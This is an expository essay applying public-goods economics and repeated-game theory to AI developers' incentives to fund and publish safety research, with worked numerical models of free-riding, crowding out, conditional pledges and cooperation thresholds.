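# Free-Riding and the Provision of AI Safety Research Under Repeated Interaction

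## What makes safety research a public good

The free-rider problem in artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is that each developer has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Safety research produces knowledge about making AI systems safe. It includes alignment research, which studies how to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model when it produces an answer. Firms that did not pay for this research can still use its findings. If Anthropic publishes a method for spotting deception in a model, Google, OpenAI and smaller developers can apply it without repeating the experiments. Each firm may therefore prefer to wait for the others' results. But the same few firms deal with each other year after year, and economists have long studied whether repeated dealings can sustain voluntary contributions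 that would not be made in a single encounter.

There is reason to expect too little safety research even without free-riding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in research and other efforts that would reduce them. A fabricated intimate image, for example, harms the person it depicts rather than the developer of the image generator. Harm to outsiders would weaken even a monopolist's incentives, whereas free-riding requires at least two developers and depends on knowledge passing from one to the other.

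### Non-rival and excludable goods

A good is non-rival if any number of parties can use it at once without using it up. A symphony is non-rival, since many people can enjoy it together, but a grain of rice is not. A good is excludable if its owner can withhold it from those who do not pay or contribute. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it off, whereas someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* traces the modern form of non-rivalry to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954 and that of excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959. A good can have either property, both or neither, which gives four kinds of good.

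| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good (food, clothes) | Club good (a film in a cinema) |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource (fish in the sea) | Public good (national defence) |

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party's use doesn't leave less for others, and it is hard to keep others from using it. A club good is also non-rival, but its members share it and withhold it from outsiders.

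A published interpretability method is a public good in this sense. An unpublished training technique is also non-rival, since ten firms could use it as easily as one, but the firm that devised it excludes the others. It is therefore listed in the table as a club good, with that firm as the only member. If several developers share a list of known threats, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only among themselves, the list is a club good in the ordinary sense. If they put the same list on an open website, it becomes a public good.

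The safety tuning of a single product is, commercially, close to a private good. Adjusting a particular model to refuse dangerous requests uses up engineers' time and computing power, and the result is of little use to a competitor with a different model, although people who never bought the product may also come to less harm. The method of tuning is more like a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, and any particular steam engine, which is both rival and excludable.

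### Disclosure as a choice

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper on economic growth, describes rivalry as a purely technological attribute and excludability as a product of both technology and law. His example of a nonrival good is the design for a hard disk drive, which takes 10,000 hours of engineering time to create. To double its output, the manufacturer needs a second factory and another hundred workers, but not a second design. Copying the design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. Skills, by contrast, are tied to a person, so training a second employee costs as much as training the first.

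The developer that makes a safety finding pays once for the experiments, including those that failed, while the next user pays only for reading the paper and for staff who can apply it. The finding is therefore non-rival whether or not the developer shares it, but it is a public good only if others cannot be kept from using it. A developer that publishes gives up its means of excluding others and cannot easily reverse this, while one that stays silent keeps a non-rival good for its own use. Developers thus partly choose whether their research is a public good, and the choice depends on what they stand to gain or lose when rivals have the finding.

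Exclusion is a matter of degree. Anyone with a receiver could listen to analogue radio, but digital technology later let broadcasters shut out listeners who had not paid. Copyright and encryption similarly restrict who can use software. Romer calls technology "nonrival, partially excludable", and he thinks the partial exclusion matters because profit-seeking firms will deliberately invest in new technology only if they can keep some of the benefit. Keeping safety research secret gives a firm a reason to pay for it, but leaves other developers to duplicate the finding or do without it. If the firm publishes instead, the finding spreads at almost no cost, but the firm can no longer charge for it.

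*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, concludes that spillovers and high upfront costs are probably leading to an undersupply of exploratory safety research. One of its examples is Constitutional AI, a published method that trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. Firms have refined such methods extensively, and these methods remain central to the leading systems. The example is good evidence of spillovers but weaker evidence of a shortage, since a private company, Anthropic, paid for the work and published it. The case for undersupply rests mainly on the general economics of research, which doesn't establish the size of the shortage.

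### Research, effort and restraint

Writers on AI safety often conflate safety research, safety effort and restraint. Safety research produces knowledge, such as the discovery that a certain pattern of activity inside a model accompanies deceptive answers. Safety effort is what a firm spends on making its own product safe, including applying known findings. For example, engineers might check their model for that pattern before release and retrain it if they find it. Restraint means developing capabilities more slowly than a firm could, for example by waiting six months to train a larger model.

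Customers can reward a firm for making its product safer, because they buy that product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads those downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it is not fully compensated for the value its investment creates. A firm that spends heavily on the safety of its own product may therefore be competing for customers, so its spending is poor evidence that it would pay for research that its competitors can use.

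Restraint has a different drawback, which is that a company loses its position in the race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a company that cuts its investment in safety to develop faster, which improves its expected place and gives the others a reason to cut theirs. This is a collective action problem, meaning that all the companies would do better by cooperating, although each expects to gain by not doing so. But this problem concerns care and speed in development. No company in it benefits from a rival's discoveries, which is what makes free-riding on research possible.

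More safety work can even lead labs to do more capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise their capability share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall to 4.1 percent if a common rule also governed the labs' speed. These are scenario figures, not estimates of the actual risk, but the mechanism matters for interpreting company pledges. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so signing it is not evidence of restraint.

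People who contribute to a common good might also refrain from depleting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes resource contribution, such as volunteering for military service, from constraint, such as limiting pollution. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, compared the two with 3,653 participants in groups of four. Some participants received 10 tokens each and could put them into a common pot. Others found 40 tokens in the pot and could each withdraw up to 10. The payoffs were formally equivalent and everyone played once. In the second of two studies, participants who could give contributed 6.56 tokens on average, and those who could take left 6.14 of the 10 they could withdraw.

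That gap was small and depended on how quickly people had to decide. It was 7.2 percent of the endowment among people who had to decide within five seconds, and 1.3 percent among those who had to wait at least ten. Companies set their research budgets slowly, so this particular effect may barely apply to them. Even so, Isler and colleagues found a difference when the payoffs were the same. Publishing a finding and delaying a product also have different payoffs, so there is even less reason to infer whether a company will do one from whether it does the other.

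### Free-riding among three firms

Free-riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that encourage it: each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more by contributing than they gain from their contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do.

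A game with three firms shows the problem in numbers. Each firm holds 10 units of research budget. A unit that a firm keeps is worth 1 to that firm. A unit that it contributes to published safety research returns 0.5 to every firm, including the contributor. If firm *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, its payoff is

10 − *c*ᵢ + 0.5 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃).

The firms decide at the same time and play once. The table gives one firm's payoff when each firm either contributes everything or keeps everything.

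| Other firms that contribute | Payoff from contributing 10 | Payoff from keeping 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 15 | 20 |
| One | 10 | 15 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |

If all three firms contribute, each gets 15. If none does, each gets 10. A firm that keeps its budget while the other two contribute gets 20, and those two get 10 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. Whatever the other two do, a firm gets 5 more by keeping its budget than by contributing it, because each unit it contributes returns only 0.5 to the firm, although it returns 1.5 to the three firms together. Firms that care only about their own payoff will therefore all keep their budgets and end with 30 units between them, when they could have had 45. Strictly speaking, nobody is free-riding at that point, because the incentive to free-ride has prevented any research from being done.

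The game simplifies the situation of AI companies. It combines producing a finding and publishing it into one act, whereas a real firm can do the research and keep the result private. It also assumes that firms benefit equally and that a rival's gain does not harm the contributor.

Repeated interaction might change the outcome, because a firm that withholds its contribution this year may lose the others' contributions next year. For instance, the others may follow a trigger strategy and stop contributing once any firm fails to contribute. That threat works only if the firms expect further rounds and care enough about them. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress could make responsible development more like a game played once.

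### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest discussion of whether AI safety is a public good. It argues that markets may under-provide AI safety because a company bears the full costs of its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits. Companies, countries and research institutions may each hold back because they know they can benefit from what others invest. The paper is a conceptual analysis that draws on climate policy, nuclear safety and global health, and it does not measure how much anyone has held back.

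Blomquist and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean more than research. They compare four international statements from 2024 and find a different good at the centre of each. Scientists from China and the West, meeting in Venice, emphasised technical safety measures and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, put scientific understanding first. A Chinese report stressed the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included all of these along with infrastructure for development. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that no single framing covers all of AI safety.

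Some of the difficulty comes from treating knowledge and protection alike. If a developer's precautions prevent a worldwide disaster, everyone benefits, including rivals, and the developer cannot exclude them. This protection is a public good even when the methods behind it are secret, and it can come from safety effort or restraint as well as from research. Others can use knowledge only after it is disclosed. Blomquist and colleagues recognise that intellectual property can restrict a new technique for a time, but they expect it to influence practice across the field eventually, partly because AI researchers have customarily shared preprints and code. There would be less reason to expect this if researchers stopped sharing their work.

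The "public good" label fits badly in other ways too. Computing power, funding and skilled researchers are all rival and excludable, so even research whose findings are free to use must compete for scarce inputs. Safety and capability are also hard to separate. Test protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms can be shared without making anyone's models much stronger, but work on alignment or reliability may improve a rival's system overall, and better interpretability may enable riskier applications. A government or company may therefore withhold a safety advance because of the capability that comes with it.

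There is also a political objection that if safety is everybody's responsibility, the few developers and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid theirs. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the label could discourage private investment, since a company has less reason to pay for developing advances it expects to share.

They also point out that public goods differ in how contributions combine. Some need the combined work of many parties, as with common standards for assessing safety. Others are only as strong as the weakest participant, because unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone. Still others need only one success, such as a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), which everyone could then adopt. The three-firm game describes only the first kind, since every unit counts the same whoever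 contributes it. Where one breakthrough is enough, a single well-funded laboratory could supply the whole industry, and additional contributors might just repeat its work.

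## Theory of a single round: how much firms contribute on their own

In the three-firm game each unit of research returned the same amount, so every firm kept its whole budget. Real research probably has diminishing returns. The first method for spotting deception in an AI model is worth more than the fiftieth, and a self-interested firm may pay for the first one even if its rivals will use it too. A standard economic model of this situation gives the amount of research that firms would fund in a single round and the amount that would be best for them as a group.

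### The basic model

Suppose that *n* firms decide at the same time how much to spend on published safety research. Firm *i* spends *s*ᵢ, and *S* is the total. Every firm gets a benefit of *v* ln(*S*), where *v* measures how much it values safety knowledge and ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises more and more slowly. Firm *i*'s payoff is

*v* ln(*S*) − *s*ᵢ.

An extra unit of research costs the firm 1 and brings it a benefit of *v*/*S*, the slope of *v* ln(*S*). The firm keeps spending while *v*/*S* is above 1 and stops when *S* = *v*. If its rivals already provide that much, it spends nothing. To maximise their combined payoff, the firms would count the benefit to all *n* of them and continue until *nv*/*S* = 1, or *S* = *nv*.

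With *v* = 6, three firms deciding separately produce 6 units of research, while the joint optimum is 18. If they share the cost equally, each gets 6 ln(6) − 2 ≈ 8.75 when deciding separately and 6 ln(18) − 6 ≈ 11.34 at the joint optimum. But when two firms spend 6 each, the third can get 6 ln(12) ≈ 14.91 by spending nothing, so the firms won't sustain the joint optimum without some further arrangement.

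A fourth firm would leave voluntary research at 6 and raise the joint optimum to 24. Varian derives the same pattern for any number of identical contributors in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, an analysis of computer security. He also shows that when contributors differ, the one with the highest benefit relative to its cost makes the entire contribution. If one of the three firms had *v* = 7, it would fund 7 units, and the others would contribute nothing because neither wants more than 6.

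A dominant developer might fund a good deal of research on these terms. Blomquist and colleagues use Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and interest to provide a public good whatever others do, although they are referring to powerful states. If one firm had *v* = 12 and the other two had *v* = 6, the large firm would fund 12 units alone, which is half the joint optimum of 24.

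The model counts only the firms' own gains. The best total for the three firms is 18 units, but many harms from AI fall on third parties, so that total may be too low for everyone else.

### Crowding out

If a foundation adds a grant of 3 to the same pool of research, the firms still stop when the total reaches 6, so they cut their own spending from 6 to 3. This one-for-one reduction is called complete crowding out. It continues until the grant reaches 6 and the firms spend nothing. Only grant money above 6 adds to the total.

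The result belongs to a more general theorem about income. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, showed that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, even if the two differ in how much they care about the good. Applied to firms, the proof has three steps:

1. Firm *i* has a budget *y*ᵢ, spends *s*ᵢ on research and keeps *c*ᵢ for other uses. A contributing firm adjusts its spending until a further unit is worth the same in either use. For any given total *S*, only one value of *c*ᵢ achieves this, so *c*ᵢ depends on *S* alone. Call it *f*ᵢ(*S*).
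2. The firm's budget is then *y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*S*) + *s*ᵢ. Adding up the budgets of all the firms gives *Y* = *f*₁(*S*) + … + *f*ₙ(*S*) + *S*, where *Y* is their combined budget.
3. Individual budgets have dropped out of this equation. Moving money between firms doesn't change *Y*, so it doesn't change *S* or any *c*ᵢ. A firm that receives 1 unit spends 1 more on research, and the firm that lost it spends 1 less.

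Warr's result holds only if everyone who gains or loses money is already contributing and nobody loses more than they were contributing. His basic proof also covers only one public good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised the result and showed that larger transfers change the total because they change who contributes.

A grant that a government pays for by taxing the contributors works the same way. For each dollar the tax moves from a firm into research, the firm contributes a dollar less. In Warr's model, a grant from outside the group adds to the resources available, so research normally rises, though by less than the grant. The logarithmic model leaves out this income effect, so a grant of 3 from any source reduces the firms' contributions by 3.

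Theorists have found several conditions under which the result fails. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the literature that followed, that taking money from non-contributors and giving it to contributors can raise the total. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

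A funder can also avoid crowding out by lowering the price of research for firms. Suppose the foundation promises 2 units for every unit a firm spends. Each unit of a firm's own money then buys 3 units of research, so the firm keeps spending until 3*v*/*S* = 1, which gives *S* = 18. The firms pay 6 and the foundation pays 12. An unconditional grant of 12 would produce only 12 units, because the firms would stop contributing. This calculation assumes that the foundation can tell new research from existing work that a firm has relabelled as safety research to collect the match.

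### Private returns to research

Companies also gain from doing safety research themselves. The work can improve their products, help them recruit and strengthen their reputation. Rivals who read the published paper don't share these gains. Adding a private return of *w* ln(*s*ᵢ) gives firm *i* a payoff of

*v* ln(*S*) + *w* ln(*s*ᵢ) − *s*ᵢ.

The firm now spends until *v*/*S* + *w*/*s*ᵢ = 1. Since *v*, *w* and *S* are the same for every firm, they all spend the same amount *s*, and *S* = *ns*. Substituting gives *v*/(*ns*) + *w*/*s* = 1, so *s* = *v*/*n* + *w* and *S* = *v* + *nw*. The joint optimum counts *v* once for each of the *n* firms, so *nv*/(*ns*) + *w*/*s* = 1, which gives *s* = *v* + *w* and *S* = *n*(*v* + *w*).

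With *n* = 3, *v* = 6 and *w* = 1, each firm spends 3 when it decides alone and 7 at the joint optimum, for totals of 9 and 21. Private returns add 3 units to both totals, so firms do more research, but the gap is still 12 because each firm deciding alone ignores what its rivals gain.

They do change the effect of a grant. If the foundation spends 3 on research at a university, the total becomes 3 + 3*s*, and each firm spends until

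6/(3 + 3*s*) + 1/*s* = 1.

The first fraction simplifies to 2/(1 + *s*). Multiplying through by *s*(1 + *s*) gives 3*s* + 1 = *s* + *s*², or *s*² − 2*s* − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is *s* = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The firms together spend 7.24 instead of 9, and the grant of 3 brings the total to 10.24. The grant raises total research by about 1.24 and displaces about 1.76 of the firms' spending, or 59 percent of the grant. The firms don't cut their spending by the full 3 because the university's work doesn't benefit their own products or reputations.

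James Andreoni had used a similar idea to explain charitable giving in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), which allowed for donors who enjoy a "warm glow" from their own gift as well as caring about the cause. He later tested crowding out in the laboratory in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993). Students in groups of three each had seven tokens to keep or contribute. The theory predicted that each would contribute three, and the group would have done best with six each. In some sessions every student had to contribute two tokens as a tax. Under complete crowding out, the average contribution including the tax would have been the same as in the other sessions. It was 0.57 tokens higher, so the students had offset 71.5 percent of the tax.

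The groups stayed together for four rounds at a time, and in the last round crowding out was 84 percent, closer to the theory's prediction. Older studies of charities and public radio, which Andreoni cites, found crowding out of only 5 to 28 percent. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem experimentally by moving income between group members. Total contributions did not change, although individuals adjusted theirs less than the theory predicts. On this evidence, complete crowding out is an upper benchmark, but the participants were students, whose reasons for giving are a poor guide to how firms would behave.

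### Does outside funding replace what companies would do anyway?

Some people who work in AI safety argue that much outside funding for safety research has little effect. They reason that a company spends on safety until another dollar there earns it no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. When outsiders do commercially useful safety work, the company's next safety dollar earns less, so the company spends less on safety. They make an exception for ambitious research that companies have little commercial reason to do.

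This argument holds fully in the basic model, where a grant of 3 units displaces 3 units of the firms' own spending. With private returns, the effect of a grant depends on who does the research. The university grant above adds 1.24 units. Suppose instead that the foundation gives each firm 1 unit for its own research, and that the firm gets the same private benefits from this research whoever pays for it. Each firm still wants to do a total of 3 units, so it cuts its own spending from 3 to 2 and the grant adds nothing.

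For a small grant to outside researchers, the displaced share is *v*/(*v* + *nw*). In the example it is 6/9, or two thirds, and it drops to 40 percent if *w* rises from 1 to 3. Stronger private incentives therefore reduce crowding out when the grant goes to outside researchers. These percentages follow from the assumed values and are not estimates for AI companies.

The exception for ambitious research also holds, but showing it requires a small change to the model. With a benefit of *v* ln(*S*), the first unit of research is always worth buying. If the benefit is *v* ln(1 + *S*) instead, the first unit is worth only about *v*, and with *v* = 0.5 and no private return, no firm pays for any. The three firms together would still do best with 0.5 units, since 1.5/(1 + *S*) = 1 at that point. A grant of 0.5 then displaces no private spending, because there is none. *When Does Regulation by Insurance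 Work?* defends public grants specifically for exploratory safety research, and crowding out is least worrying for that kind of research.

Which research has a high private return is partly an empirical question, but Tsoy gives one reason to expect a high return from preventing everyday errors. In his model, travel agencies might use a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The AI provider suffers no reputational harm, but it still gains from preventing such mistakes because it can negotiate better fees for a safer model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the spending he considers, such as collecting more training data, is closer to safety effort than to safety research.

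The argument's proponents also expect companies to put most of the money they save into developing capabilities faster. In the model, displaced money just goes back to the firm, so this step can't be tested there.

### Discovery and adoption

So far, only the total of the firms' contributions has mattered. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out how free-riding changes when only the largest or the smallest contribution counts instead. The outcomes below are for three firms with *v* = 6 and no private return.

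| What counts | Level when firms decide alone | Joint optimum | Who pays when firms decide alone |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sum of efforts | 6 | 18 | Any split that adds up to 6 |
| Best single effort | 6 | 18 | One firm pays 6 |
| Weakest effort | Any common level up to 6 | 6 | Every firm pays the same |

Discovery can resemble the best-effort case, since one laboratory's test for deception adds little if another laboratory has a better one. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, put the technical problems of controlling a superintelligent system in this category, alongside defence against asteroids, and treated restraint between countries separately. It considered a world in which governments develop the technology, and it expected at least one of them to find a serious attempt at solving these problems worthwhile.

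That optimism depends on the cost. Suppose that a discovery is worth 6 to each of three firms. If it costs 5, a firm would gain 1 by paying for it alone, but each would prefer to let another firm pay and gain 6. They might all wait, or two might pay for the same work. If it costs 8, no firm will pay alone, although the discovery is worth 18 to the three together. Much safety research also builds up through many partial results, and the sum of efforts describes that research better.

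Adoption can resemble the weakest-effort case when an accident at one developer would harm everyone. If two of three firms take precautions at level 4, the third gains nothing by going to 5 and loses by dropping to 3, since its own protection falls too. Each firm therefore matches the others up to level 6, which is also the joint optimum, so no firm free-rides. However, level 2 is just as stable as level 6, so the firms may all do little because each expects little from the others.

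Unequal firms make adoption harder. If one has *v* = 2, it stops at 2, and the other two have no reason to do more. The joint optimum would be (6 + 6 + 2)/3 ≈ 4.67. Paying the least willing firm to apply known methods would help, but more research funding for the careful firms wouldn't. Uncertainty is another obstacle. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that even the best equilibrium for weakest-effort goods is inefficient when participants know only their own costs.

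Laboratory results broadly agree with Hirshleifer's analysis. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute one after another and found the least free-riding for weakest-effort goods and the most for best-effort goods. So an industry could be fairly good at adopting safety methods but still leave it to someone else to discover them.

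### Pledges that depend on others

A firm might be willing to pay its share of the joint optimum if it were sure the others would pay theirs. A conditional pledge provides that assurance. Suppose each of the three firms can sign a contract to spend 6 on research, which takes effect only if all three sign. If any firm doesn't sign, each spends 2, as in the basic model.

| Other firms that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
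|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 11.34 | 8.75 |
| One | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Neither | 8.75 | 8.75 |

Signing never leaves a firm worse off, and the firm gains 2.59 if the others have signed. Without the condition, a firm whose rivals had committed to spending 6 each would get 14.91 by staying out. The condition removes that option because there is no research to free-ride on unless the firm signs too. It would also solve the problem of the discovery that costs 8, since each firm could pledge a third of the cost and gain 3.33.

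If the contract takes effect with only two signatures, a firm that expects both others to sign will again stay out, because it gets 14.91 by staying out and 11.34 by signing. Two firms may still sign, since each then gets 6 ln(12) − 6 ≈ 8.91, slightly more than the 8.75 it gets without a contract. They produce 12 units, which the third firm uses without contributing. Requiring every firm to sign prevents this, but then any one firm can block the contract by refusing.

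*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes an agreement of this kind for AI firms. Signatories would promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits, and the promise would bind only if all competitors signed. The model concerns how carefully firms develop AI during a race, not how much research they publish, so its results on safety don't carry over. But its reasoning about signing still applies, and joining is rational as long as a firm is better off with everyone in the agreement than with nobody in it.

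Bova and colleagues also recognise that firms must believe that the others will keep their word. A company with enormous AI profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A research pledge involves smaller sums, which firms could pay to a third party in advance, but payments are easier to check than the quality of the research or whether a firm has published all of it. Governments could also compel firms to contribute. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring AI firms to insure one another through a mutual insurer would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. Enforcement may matter less for adoption, because no firm gains by falling below a level that it expects the others to keep. But in a single round of discovery, a firm that can benefit from the others' contributions while withholding its own still has an incentive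 to do so.

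## Theory of repeated rounds: when contributions can last

Firms that deal with each other year after year are playing a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each round. The best-known result about such games is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof.

### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain, as an equilibrium, almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs.

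In Friedman's (1971) *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, players cooperate until someone deviates, then play the single-round equilibrium in every later round. This simple strategy can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to the single-round equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to outcomes that some players like less than the single-round equilibrium. With more than two players, their proof needs a technical condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment.

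The two versions give the same result for the three-firm game. A firm that keeps its budget gets at least 10, and it gets exactly 10 if its competitors contribute nothing. This is also what happens in a single round, so a permanent end to contributions is the harshest threat in the game, and if it doesn't deter free-riding, no other threat in the game will.

The folk theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. As Rasmusen (1992) summarises it, an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. In one, nobody ever contributes, however patient the firms are, because a firm that expects nothing from the others has no reason to start. In another, one of the three firms contributes 5 and gets 17.5, while the other two each contribute 10 and get 12.5. Those two do better than the 10 they would get without research, so they will tolerate a partial free-rider if they are patient enough.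 Models of restraint have the same difficulty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which examines when AI firms would slow down without government intervention, finds that a racing equilibrium remains possible even when safety progress is almost as fast as development can go.

### How patient the firms must be

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to the next round's payoff. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes in the next round and 8.1 if it comes in the round after that. The factor also accounts for the chance that there is no next round.

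Suppose that *n* firms each have one unit of budget per round, and that a contributed unit returns *m* to every firm. This *m* is the marginal per capita return. As in the three-firm game, *m* is below 1 and *nm* is above 1. The firms follow a trigger strategy, so one missed contribution ends all later ones. Whether a firm gains by cheating depends on four steps:

1. In the round when it cheats, the firm keeps its unit and forgoes the return on it, so it gains 1 − *m*.
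2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of *nm*, so it loses *nm* − 1.
3. Since δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), the later losses are worth (*nm* − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) today.
4. The firm keeps contributing if those losses are at least 1 − *m*. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (1 − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

For three firms and a return of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 × 2) = 0.5. A firm that cheats gets 20 once and 10 in every later round, instead of 15 every round. It gains 5 now and loses 5 in each later round, and the losses outweigh the gain if the firm gives the next round's payoff more than half the weight of the current round's.

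Fudenberg and Maskin give a two-player example with the same threshold, where the players never cooperate below one half and can cooperate fully at exactly one half. The three-firm game changes just as abruptly. Firms too impatient to sustain contributions of 10 can't sustain contributions of 1 either, because asking for less reduces what a cheater saves and what it later loses in the same proportion.

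This changes when research has diminishing returns, as in the logarithmic model with three firms and *v* = 6. At the joint optimum, each firm spends 6 and gets 11.34 per round. A firm that cheats gets 14.91 once, then 8.75 per round after everyone goes back to spending 2. The threshold is therefore (14.91 − 11.34)/(14.91 − 8.75) ≈ 0.58. If the firms agree on only 3 units each, the threshold drops to 0.28. Firms too impatient to sustain the joint optimum of 18 units might therefore still sustain 9, which is more than the 6 they would fund separately.

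### The number of firms

Adding firms can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on what happens to the value of research when more firms use it.

| Number of firms | Threshold if a unit returns 0.5 to each firm | Threshold if a unit returns 1.5 in total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

When each firm's return stays at 0.5, every additional contributor increases what a cheater stands to lose, while the amount the cheater saves stays the same, so the threshold falls towards zero. When the total return stays at 1.5, each firm's share shrinks as the group grows. A firm then gives up less by keeping its budget, and the threshold rises towards two thirds.

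A constant return per firm fits findings that are equally useful to every firm, such as a way to prevent a disaster that would harm them all, while a constant total return fits findings that firms use to compete for a limited number of customers. Most safety research probably lies between the two. With only a handful of leading developers, how much each gains from a finding may matter more than exactly how many there are.

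Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, reaches a result similar to the more favourable column. If the group provides a fixed amount of the public good, the discount factor needed for cooperation goes to zero as the group grows, so even a large group can cooperate. Wang and Zudenkova assume that members may be temporarily unable to contribute, and that only the affected member knows this. In their model, enlarging the group first helps cooperation and then hurts it. An AI start-up that has run short of money is in much the same position, since its competitors may be unable to tell it from a free-rider.

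### Slow detection and false alarms

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that everyone sees a missing contribution before the next round. In practice firms see what their competitors publish and have to guess at the rest. Suppose they notice cheating only after *L* rounds. The cheater gains 1 − *m* in each of those rounds and loses *nm* − 1 in every round after them. It will contribute if

δᴸ ≥ (1 − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)),

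so the new threshold is the *L*-th root of the old one. For the three firms it rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if detection takes two rounds, and to 0.84 if it takes four. Faster reporting of research can thus do as much for cooperation as greater patience. If a round is a year, cutting the delay from four years to two would allow firms with a discount factor of 0.75 to cooperate when they otherwise could not.

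Firms must also be able to tell who cheated. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) prove a folk theorem for players who see only a public signal of one another's actions. Their central condition is that deviations by different players must lead to different probabilities of public outcomes. Research papers help meet this condition because they carry their authors' names. A joint research fund that announced only its total would make it hard to meet, because a shortfall would look the same whichever firm caused it.

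Even with names attached, a year without papers could mean that a firm hid a result or that its experiments failed. Suppose failed experiments set off the trigger with probability *f* in each round, even though all three firms are contributing. Cooperation then survives into the next round with probability 1 − *f*, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − *f*), which is 0.625 when *f* = 0.2. Never forgiving is also wasteful, since an honest failure will eventually end the arrangement for good.

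The firms could instead suspend contributions for a few rounds and then resume. In the three-firm game without false alarms, a one-round suspension does not deter cheating at any discount factor below 1, because the cheater gains 5 now and loses only 5 a round later. A two-round suspension deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.62, and a three-round suspension does so if it is at least 0.54. Firms need only a little more patience for a three-round suspension than for a permanent one, and it does much less damage when a firm is wrongly suspected of cheating.

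### When the future is short

The discount factor combines ordinary impatience with the risk that the relationship will end. If a firm values a guaranteed payoff next year at 90 percent of the same payoff now and sees a 20 percent chance that this round will be the last, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is enough for the three firms to cooperate if detection takes two years, but not if it takes four.

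A firm that pulls far ahead of its competitors may no longer need their research, and so have no reason to keep contributing. It may also foresee this before they do, and decide to stop while they still expect many more rounds. A catastrophe that destroyed the industry would end the game for everyone, so a higher risk of one lowers every firm's discount factor.

Safety research complicates this last point because it can raise the discount factor by making an accident less likely. Suppose the discount factor is 0.45 while the firms do research and 0.36 once they have stopped. A firm that always contributes gets 15/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 27.3 in present value. One that cheats gets 20 now and 0.45 × 10/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 7.0 later, or 27.0 in total. Contributing is slightly better, although 0.45 is below the usual threshold. The prospect of a disaster, which discourages cooperation when the firms can't affect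 it, may therefore encourage cooperation when their research would prevent it.

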